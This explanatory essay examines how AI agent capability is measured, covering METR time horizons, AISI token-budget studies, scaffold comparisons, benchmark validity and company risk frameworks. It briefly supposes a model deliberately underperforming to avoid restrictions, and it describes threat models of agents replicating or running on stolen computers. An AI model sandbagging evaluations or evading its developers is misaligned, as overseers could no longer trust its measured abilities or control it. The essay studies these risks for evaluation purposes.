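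Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even when AI can do every task that someone can specify, because they will handle the hard-to-define work between tasks. His precedent is software, where AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but teams still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most office and research jobs will bring no sudden break. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he writes that a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement could overturn the "normal technology" view.

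## The view that tests understate what agents can do

Many of the people who run the tests are less willing than Kapoor and Narayanan to take an agent's failures as evidence of what it can't do. A pass shows that the agent can do the task, unless it cheated or got lucky, but an agent that fails might succeed with a different scaffold, budget or grader. People who hold this third view therefore treat a benchmark score as a lower bound on ability.

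### Failures that say little about ability

Some failures come from faults in the test. When METR (2026) compared several scaffolds, its scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found the fault by reading failed runs, then re-scored the affected ones. MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, so a model can hardly score above 93% without cheating, as Lee points out. Rein told AXRP that researchers call such a limit a "noise ceiling".

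Faults of this kind matter more as agents improve. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, they account for a tenth of an agent's failures when it passes half of all tasks, and half of its failures when it passes 90%.

An agent may also refuse a task, especially one that looks like an attack on someone's computer. The refusal results from how its developer trained it to behave and doesn't show whether it has the skill. A model could also fail on purpose, for instance if it inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions.

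The way METR times people can also lower agents' measured time horizons. METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it times its tasks, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raises time horizons by 28 to 47%.

### How scores rise with the budget

Evaluators limit the resources an agent can use on each attempt, usually by capping the number of tokens (words and word fragments) the model reads and writes. Until recently the cap made little difference, because most agents got stuck or lost track of their work long before they reached it. In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the cap now made a difference.

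AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports how models from November 2025 and earlier performed on private hacking exercises run by AISI and a company called Irregular. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The scaffold condensed older parts of the agents' record so that they could keep going that long. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, and agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain required more tokens than the last. AISI's runs still cost only about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

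In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks covering more than hacking. All six models used the same simple scaffold. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts, the feedback after each answer showed whether it was right, and in the other five it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the researchers counted the best one.

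| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | Work through typed commands | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
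| HealthBench | Health advice, graded on doctors' criteria | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The FrontierMath sample also had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points amounts to between one and two problems.

The two software benchmarks gained little because the "usual" budgets in the table, the largest in published tests, were already large. Raising a smaller budget makes a big difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. METR had given Claude Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million. When METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 to 32 million, the time horizon barely moved. Tight budgets therefore probably didn't lower the time horizons on METR's chart much, at least for models from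 late 2025.

The danger is greater for long tasks. AISI looked at the cheapest successful run on each of 211 METR tasks and 78 hacking tasks of its own, and found that the tokens needed grow with the time t that a person would take:

tokens ∝ t^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1

A task twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, so a fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, an AISI test that simulates a network attack, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

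A token cap can also distort the trend. AISI recalculated the 80% time horizons on its hacking tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. The best models' horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. The 14-hour figure is uncertain, though, because it is probably longer than any task the agents attempted. As of May 2026, the longest task in this collection took 12 hours, according to AISI.

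With 20 times as many tokens, another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, which is within the range of the tasks. AISI's formula implies that this sixfold increase would have been at least twentyfold if the token budget had been the only constraint. The smaller budget had hidden some of the model's ability, but the model's own limits also restricted its horizon.

AISI thinks a larger budget helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. This fits the HealthBench result, where scores stayed flat as the budget grew. Tests may therefore understate agents mostly on verifiable work, where sceptics already accept that agents are strong. In the open-ended research runs by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, the agents left more than half of their budget unspent, so a larger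 one would hardly have helped.

### METR's scaffolds and commercial ones

Some readers of METR's chart suspected that METR's plain scaffolds limited models' performance, since Anthropic and OpenAI had put a lot of work into their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR compared the two kinds of scaffold on its tasks. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop much like the basic scaffold of its 2025 study. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. METR then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold did better.

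Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so GPT-5 may have done slightly worse in Codex, OpenAI's own product, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR had seen no major improvement in earlier experiments with other models either.

The run records suggest that the commercial products didn't do better because people usually check in on them as they work, and nobody does on METR's tasks. GPT-5 often finished its work in Codex with a short report to a nonexistent user, offering to save its changes. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

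METR thought small changes, such as prompts telling the agent not to give up early, might help moderately. It also thought GPT-5-Codex, a related model, might be much better at using Codex, but doubted that this would more than double the time horizon. The time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, so even a gain that large would change the long-run trend little.

### Running out of hard tasks

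A benchmark can also understate agents by being too easy. On an ordinary test, the scores bunch together near the top. According to Lee, leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU since 2024. METR's estimates instead become unstable, because the fitted curve can locate the limit of an agent's ability only if the agent fails some tasks, and the strongest agents fail very few of METR's.

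This problem is severe for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that some readers thought had "broken" the chart. METR estimated its time horizon at "at least" 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so one more success raises the pass rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points.

Under METR's formula with a slope of 1, an agent with an 8.5-hour horizon passes a 16-hour task 35% of the time, and one with a 55-hour horizon passes it 77% of the time. Over five such tasks, they would average 1.7 and 3.9 passes, so little evidence separates the two ends of that interval. METR called measurements in this range "unstable and less meaningful". A horizon of "at least" 16 hours is also not guaranteed, because the interval extends well below 16.

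Claude Opus 4.6 had already come close to this point. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. Even so, METR said in a January 2026 note that it made little sense to ask whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

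AISI has the same problem with its hacking tasks. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed nearly all of the longest ones even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. Its horizon estimates therefore depend on a cap that makes these agents look weaker.

Harder tasks are the obvious remedy for saturated tests, but they can reveal hidden weaknesses as well as hidden strengths. Newsroom America reports that when METR extended its tests in November 2026, it also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

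### Models that nobody outside has tested

The public record also leaves out some of the strongest systems. METR warns readers not to treat its results as "a complete record of the most capable models". Each evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR can't cover every release. Its results page had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and in early September 2026 the newest entry was from 8 May. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and METR published its horizon in February. If horizons double every four months, a two-month delay means the longest horizon on the chart is about 30% shorter than that of the best model available.

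Unreleased models are harder to cover because METR publishes a model's time horizon only after its release. Developers sometimes give METR earlier access or share internal information, but they set the conditions. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR found that the model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend. Anthropic said it redacted METR's October 2026 assessment to remove information that could help competitors move faster.

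A model can also change after a test. METR's figure for Mythos Preview is for an early version. McFadyen and colleagues note that AISI later tested a newer version, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

Evaluators also rarely test teams of agents, although a team might manage work that one agent can't. McFadyen and colleagues tested splitting a fixed budget among several independent attempts, which helped most on question-and-answer benchmarks and least on tasks in which the agent keeps changing the same computer environment. But independent attempts can't divide up a project or correct one another, so the result is little evidence of what real teams can do.

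### How much of the competence people supply

Sceptics can draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If a score depends heavily on the setup, the people who built the setup supplied some of the competence credited to the agent. METR's staff choose a scaffold to suit each model. Benchmark designers write clear instructions, provide the right tools and decide what counts as finished. An agent in an ordinary workplace might have none of this.

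The best evidence for this reading comes from the feedback McFadyen and colleagues gave their models. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers raised success by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each one was right, and by 9.3 points when it didn't. Most of the improvement therefore depended on an answer key that people had written. Even the 9.3 points are generous, because the researchers counted any correct answer, including one the model later abandoned.

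Success rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates on SWE-Bench Pro did not change, because models kept correct answers once they had found them. A small pilot suggested that another language model could often pick out the right answer on some of the benchmarks, which would reduce the need for a human answer key.

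Raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million is a different kind of help, because the extra reasoning is still the agent's own. On FrontierMath, the larger budget added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without, so the gain hardly depended on the answer key. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

Researchers can separate hidden ability from human help more directly by testing agents on held-out tasks, which nobody used while adjusting the setup. Suppose an engineer improves a scaffold after watching an agent fail on practice tasks. If the change only removed an obstacle, such as a confusing tool, it should also help on new tasks, whereas any gain from hints built in for the practice tasks should disappear. METR guards against mistaking such gains for ability by using a separate set of practice tasks.

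METR's 2025 study mostly ran old and new models in the same general-purpose scaffold, which rules out a better scaffold as the reason for the gains. McFadyen and colleagues did the same across several fields, counting a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it at least twice. Later models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks compared, including one of hacking tasks. AISI could not determine exactly how much of its own result came from the scaffold, but it too found that newer models made better use of large budgets with the same type of scaffold.

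When METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own simple loop, the products did not easily beat it. This is evidence against the view that people's work on scaffolds supplies much of the competence, and also against the view that METR's scaffolds make agents look much less able than they are. For well-specified software tasks, most of the skill seems to be in the model.

Both checks still involve some human help. METR's held-out tasks still come with instructions, tools and a grader that people prepared, so passing them doesn't show that an agent could turn a vague aim into a workable task by itself.

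## Whether general autonomy can be measured

People use "autonomy" to mean several abilities, including turning a vague aim into a workable task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found that every definition of an AI agent includes autonomy but that researchers have no standard way to measure it. If these abilities are separate, a rising score on one kind of test can't show that all of them are improving.

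### What people mean by autonomy

| Meaning | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Working for a long time without help | Finishing long tasks with nobody stepping in |
| Acting in unfamiliar fields | Succeeding at work unlike anything in training |
| Setting one's own subgoals | Turning a broad aim into tasks, and dropping those that lead nowhere |
| Sustaining and copying oneself | Obtaining money and computers, and running copies on them |
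| Having freedom from users | How rarely people approve, check or interrupt the agent's actions |

METR's time horizon is a candidate measure of the first ability. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) describes it as a measure of "directed" autonomy, meaning how much a system can do once it has been told to act alone. But finishing long tasks doesn't imply a lasting memory. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that a scaffold can enable a model to finish a task far longer than the text it can process at once by repeatedly summarising earlier work. The same agent may start its next session with no memory of the last one.

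Generality is separate from autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and apply this scheme to systems including a Waymo self-driving car and an early version of ChatGPT. The car drives without a human driver but does nothing else, whereas the chatbot could discuss almost any subject but responded only when a person sent it a message.

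Some researchers treat autonomy as separate from ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far a designer lets an agent run without its user. Their five levels follow the user's role, from operator to observer, and they illustrate all five with the same agent handling the same request. By this definition, a developer can make an agent more autonomous just by removing an approval button. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) therefore rates what an agent can do and what it is permitted to do on separate scales. Yet most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

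Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on how much freedom users give agents. In Claude Code, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model, so Anthropic thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product also played a part. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%, which suggests they had moved from approving each action to watching for problems.

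Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and contrasts these stretches with the nearly five-hour time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. That comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly concedes, because an agent seven times as fast as a person would finish five hours of human work in about 43 minutes. Figures from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. Claude Code is also used overwhelmingly for software, so these figures provide little evidence about autonomy in other fields.

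### What would show that tests measure one quality

General autonomy is a construct, a quality that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from test results. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence of the quality it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities like personality, which have no direct measurement to check a questionnaire against.

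For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of qualities whose meaning researchers dispute. About 61% of the benchmarks measured a quality made up of several parts. One test of "agentic capabilities", for example, required both recognising what a user wants and producing output in a fixed format. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests released outside those conferences, so its percentages may not hold for the newest agent benchmarks.

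Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite quality separately and checking whether failures have an unrelated cause, such as the answer format. A convincing case that tests measure general autonomy would need tests from several fields, built by different teams and graded in different ways. Models of about the same age should rank similarly on all of them, which psychologists call convergent validity. Their rankings should be less similar on tests of something else, such as recalling facts in a single reply. Psychologists call this discriminant validity. Scores should also predict success at new kinds of work. The case would fail if rankings on agent tests matched those on fact-recall tests more closely than they matched one another, if they matched one another only when the tests shared a grader, or if training for one test improved results on that test alone.

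Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran checks of this kind on 56 benchmarks with 53 models. Scores on reasoning benchmarks agreed with scores on knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another, so they gave little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as two qualities. The method can detect a real difference, though. It clearly separated tests of refusing harmful requests from tests of refusing harmless ones, even though models that refused more of the first also tended to refuse more of the second.

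Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's format sometimes mattered more than its subject. Scores on benchmarks where a language model graded free-form answers tended to agree with one another, even across subjects. Accuracy scores on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, agreed better with scores on reasoning tests than with those on other bias tests. A typical BBQ question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. Failure on a long agent task is similarly ambiguous, because the agent may have lacked persistence or a single piece of knowledge. The study covered only tasks that a model answers in a single reply, so it doesn't show whether agent tests measure anything beyond general skill at benchmarks.

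### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts that general skill into one number. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks, using models that took several of them to work out how hard each one is compared with the rest. This makes it possible to compare an old model with a new one even if they have no useful test in common. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

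expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. METR's curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the model's time horizon as the capability and the logarithm of the time a task takes people as the difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and α together from the models' scores.

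WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but α is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should therefore score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two.

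The index's formula gives each model a single capability number, so it assumes one underlying quality and can't be used to prove that one exists. Better evidence comes from checking how closely that number reproduces a model's scores on separate benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay published after the release of Google's Gemini 3, reports a very good match.

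### Whether one factor explains the scores

Other researchers have looked for the common quality using factor analysis and related methods, which find the weighted sum of test scores that explains the most variation between models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that a single factor explained 90% of the variation across five benchmarks and 19 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported 75% for ten benchmarks and 156 models, and the figure in Epoch's essay was about half. The general factor in human intelligence tests typically explains 40 to 60%.

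Release dates alone could produce figures this high. Suppose developers improve two unrelated skills, solving chess problems and translating Welsh, by working on each separately. Four models come out in 2023 and four in 2025, with these scores for chess and Welsh:

| Year | First model | Second model | Third model | Fourth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 and 20 | 20 and 40 | 40 and 20 | 40 and 40 |
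| 2025 | 60 and 60 | 60 and 80 | 80 and 60 | 80 and 80 |

Within either year, the models' chess and Welsh scores are uncorrelated. Across all eight models, the correlation is 0.8, only because the newer models are better at both. The average on each test is 50. The products of each model's two distances from that average add up to 3,200, and the squared distances on either test add up to 4,000, so the correlation is 3,200/4,000, or 0.8. With two tests, a single factor then explains (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%, of the variation, the same share that Krakauer found.

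Real scores have this problem to some degree. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Krakauer raises the same concern and also examines narrower periods, using four benchmarks. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one factor still explained 92% of the variation, so release date probably doesn't fully explain the correlation. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, it explained 64%. That could mean that models have begun to specialise, but four are far too few to tell.

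Model size could also cause scores on different tests to correlate, since larger models tend to be better at most things. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 sets of short text problems. The average correlation between scores on them was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. Size therefore accounts for some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

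A common factor may also be useful, whatever causes it, if it predicts results on new tests. Kearns hid each of the 19 problem sets in turn and estimated the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden set to work out how those abilities related to it, and predicted the top 20%. On all 19 sets, these predictions had smaller errors than predictions from model size alone. This is evidence that skill carries over between tests, but not that there is exactly one factor. Kearns used five, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) used three for its predictions even though the first explained almost 70% of the variation. Predicting results on one set of text puzzles from 18 others is also much easier than predicting whether an agent can run a project in a new field.

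How far such predictions extend depends on why the general factor exists. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one ability underlies all the tests, with a "contingent" one, in which developers pay to improve many separate skills at once because customers want them all. Scores look much the same under either explanation, but if the contingent one is right, agents will stay weak at any work that developers neglect. Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual skill they haven't trained on to see whether the general factor predicts their scores, though outsiders rarely know what the training data contained.

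Besides the general factor, Epoch found a weaker second factor, which it named "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it. Its weights were positive for simulated office work, operating a desktop computer and playing a factory-building game, and negative for video and very hard mathematics. If this factor is real, skill at agent tasks is partly separate from general capability, and a combined index can miss some of that skill. But the factor barely stood out from noise, and it may reflect Anthropic's priorities more than a distinct ability.

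### Autonomy in risk frameworks

AI companies have faced the same measurement problem in their risk frameworks, the policies that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards those abilities require. The early frameworks treated autonomy as a danger in itself. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested agents for "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning the ability to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. The agents could complete only the easiest of the 12 tasks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published that December, made "model autonomy" one of its four risk categories. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 also had an autonomy category, with a threshold for models that could pay for and run additional copies of themselves on rented hardware.

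All three companies with the best-known frameworks then moved to narrower thresholds. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its replication threshold with one for automating AI research. It kept general autonomy only as a checkpoint. A model that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours would get more testing but would not automatically require stricter safeguards. In February 2025, Google DeepMind dropped its separate autonomy category and kept its thresholds for machine-learning research. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced "model autonomy" with "AI self-improvement" and moved long-range autonomy and replication to a list of topics for further research.

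The narrower thresholds have the advantage of specifying a route to harm. An agent that can do an eight-hour programming task may be unable to earn money or hide from its developer, so a general autonomy threshold could require burdensome safeguards for a harmless coding tool. Testers can also compare an agent's research with that of a company's own researchers, but there is no agreed standard for general autonomy.

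Cyberattacks, sabotage and self-replication all depend on working unsupervised for a long time. A framework that tests only for skill at AI research could miss an agent that is a mediocre researcher but good at keeping itself running on stolen computers. Research automation is hard to measure too, as METR found at Anthropic. Companies could reduce both problems by basing safeguards on narrow capability thresholds and using separate tests of persistence, replication and work in unfamiliar fields as early warnings.

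## Whether human completion time is a sound measure

METR's chart measures tasks by how long they take humans, so errors in the recorded human times become errors in the agents' time horizons. Nathan Witkin made the fullest case against those times in Transformer in January 2026, concluding that the METR graph "cannot be saved". In a note for METR the same month, Thomas Kwa accepted several of the weaknesses Witkin describes but defended the long-run trend. Much of the disagreement is about whether the errors are about the same size for short and long tasks. If they are, the chart still gives the correct growth rate despite the errors in the horizons.

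### How METR collected the times

Witkin objects that METR timed too few people. Its 2025 study relied on 286 successful attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or about three per task. METR recruited the HCAST testers mainly through its employees' professional networks. Each tester did about four tasks, so one slow person could affect several results. Witkin thinks such a sample can't represent software engineers, let alone humans in general.

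METR also paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, which rewards slow work. Testers who completed a task got a bonus of half the hourly rate for the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person got a further bonus at the full rate. Witkin argues that most testers had little hope of being fastest and so earned more by going slowly.

The pay incentive was mixed. On a task that takes testers an average of four hours, at $75 an hour, the speed bonus is $300 and an extra hour of slow work earns $75. Working an hour longer earns a tester more only if it lowers their chance of the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. With about three people on each task, only strong testers had a reason to hurry.

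METR's own observations give Witkin better evidence. Its staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another. Some were working outside their speciality.

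Kwa and colleagues found the largest gap in completion times when they gave contractors a few problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained the software. METR says its task times probably overestimate how long an expert would need.

### Newcomers and maintainers

Whether the recorded times are too long depends on what they are used for. Kwa and colleagues also tested AI agents on the problems from METR's software. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. If a repair takes a maintainer 10 minutes and a contractor 100, agents succeed at it about as often as at other 100-minute tasks. Like a contractor, an agent starts with no knowledge of the project, so the contractor's time is a better guide to whether the agent will succeed.

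An employer who wants to know whether an agent could replace the maintainer needs the maintainer's completion time instead. Dividing Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes by 5 gives 58 minutes, and dividing it by 18 gives 16 minutes. If horizons double every four months, agents would need another 9 to 17 months to reach 4 hours 49 minutes in maintainers' time. The range is rough because it comes from a small set of problems at one organisation.

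Human completion times also depend on the tools people may use. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a different benchmark, assumes a median AI researcher without AI help, but notes that METR let people use AI language models on the RE-Bench tasks. People finish sooner with AI help, so if METR repeated its measurements with today's tools, it would probably record shorter times and therefore shorter horizons for the same agents.

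### Averages and failed attempts

METR records the geometric mean of people's completion times, which is shorter than the ordinary average. If three people take 2, 4 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 16, or 5.0 hours, while the ordinary average is 7.3 hours. Kwa estimates that ordinary averages would make METR's task lengths about 25% longer. The geometric mean is closer to the time a typical person needs, but a manager planning a budget would want the ordinary average because it reflects the total hours worked.

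Leaving out failed attempts has a larger effect, because 272 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed. If two people finished a task in 3 and 5 hours and two others gave up after 6, METR would record 3.9 hours, even though half the group would have needed more than 6.

Kwa defends excluding failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, but agrees that counting them would make the recorded times longer. ErnestScribbler found that counting them increased time horizons by 28 to 47%, which offsets part of the inflation that Witkin describes.

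*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* accounts for human failures by defining an agent's horizon as the longest task length at which the agent is at least as reliable as METR's testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The result is fragile because it depends on where two falling curves cross, the agent's success rate and the testers'. When they fall at nearly the same pace, a small change in either can move the crossing point enormously. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* provides an example. The horizon in its title is more than 800,000 years, but if better-motivated people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on this measure would be 35.9 minutes. The same change would move the estimated date when agents match people only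 from early to late 2026.

### Whether the errors cancel

If the recorded human times were off by the same proportion at every task length, the growth rate would be unchanged, but Witkin thinks the errors are probably uneven. A specialist might finish a long task in a fraction of the recorded time but couldn't do a very short one much faster.

Suppose the recorded time is twice the true time for one-hour tasks and five times the true time for ten-hour tasks. An agent whose horizon appears to rise from 1 hour to 10 hours within a year has really gone from 30 minutes to 2 hours. The tenfold rise is really fourfold, and the doubling time is 12/log₂ 4, or 6 months, instead of 12/log₂ 10, or 3.6 months. Other amounts of uneven inflation would have these effects:

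| Inflation at ten hours, compared with one hour | Real growth in the year | Real doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10 times | 3.6 months |
| 2 times as much | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| 2.5 times as much, as in the example | 4 times | 6 months |
| 5 times as much | 2 times | 12 months |

The long-run trend since 2019 is much less sensitive to this kind of error because it covers nearly twelve doublings. If METR inflated human completion times 2.5 times as much for tasks near o3's horizon as for tasks near GPT-2's, the long-run doubling time would be about eight months instead of seven. An error large enough to remove most of the recent acceleration would therefore barely change the long-run trend.

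Nobody has shown that inflation rises with task length in this way. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so inflation differs between tasks, but the sample is too small to reveal a pattern. Several other errors would make the measured growth slower than the actual growth.

| Source of error | Effect on the recorded times | Effect on measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors are slower than maintainers by the same factor at every length | All too long | None |
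| Specialists would save proportionally more time on long tasks | Long tasks too long | Too fast |
| People spend a fixed amount of time on instructions | Short tasks too long | Too slow |
| METR leaves out failed attempts, which are commoner on longer tasks | Long tasks too short | Too slow |
| More skilled people timed the harder tasks | Long tasks too short | Too slow |
| Chance errors push some tasks to the top of the scale | Longest tasks too long | Too fast for the newest models |

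Public solutions to some of METR's tasks could also distort the trend by making those tasks easier for agents without changing how long they take people.

METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, as Witkin points out. Witkin expected intervals for the human times to be "enormous". But when ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty, the intervals for the time horizons widened by only 14%, because errors that vary randomly from task to task largely average out.

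A different test, which assumed a consistent error as large as the usual spread between people, shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 but hardly changed the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test the one bias that might change the doubling time, which would arise if more skilled people set the times for the harder tasks.

Similar growth on other benchmarks doesn't rule out uneven errors either. In a reply to readers, Witkin pointed out that many of the human times for those benchmarks are annotators' guesses, and that developers train their models heavily for those benchmarks. If annotators tend to overestimate how long the longer tasks take, the other benchmarks will have the same bias as METR's.

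### Chance errors in the longest tasks

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry used METR's data to compare different people's times on the same tasks and concluded that 80% of individual times were within about a factor of 3 of the true value. If the errors are independent, averaging three people's times reduces this to a factor of about 1.8. The factor was about 4 for researchers' guesses of the times.

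In version 1.1, METR used an expert's estimate of human completion time for 29% of the tasks, and did so more often for long ones, as Cotra notes. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example in which METR's data put the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Errors in human completion times matter most for the longest tasks. Some of METR's longest tasks rank among the longest because the testers happened to be slow or because somebody guessed too high a time. The longest recorded times are therefore too long on average, and agents that pass those tasks get too much credit. Errors on shorter tasks go in both directions and have less effect on the 50% horizon.

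To estimate the size of this effect, Barry added more noise to the task times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extended the pattern backwards to estimate the horizons with no noise. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very uncertain, and Barry could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% for leading models. For models released before Opus 4.5, the noise had little effect on 50% horizons.

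That difference between older and newer models could account for part of the recent acceleration. From o3 in April 2025 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon rose from 110 minutes to about 12 hours, which implies a doubling time of 3.7 months. Barry's lower figure for Opus 4.6 implies 4.9 months. These estimates are rough because the two horizons come from different versions of METR's task collection, and a comparison of two models is less stable than a trend fitted to many. But even the slower rate is faster than the long-run trend.

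Barry also tried counting every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so the long horizons can't be due to a few extreme overestimates of task length.

### Whether human time predicts difficulty

Human completion times, even if measured perfectly, are of little use unless they predict which tasks agents fail. In METR's 2025 study, human time explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success across tasks. But tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI, so a set of tasks that was unusually easy for AI would raise every model's time horizon.

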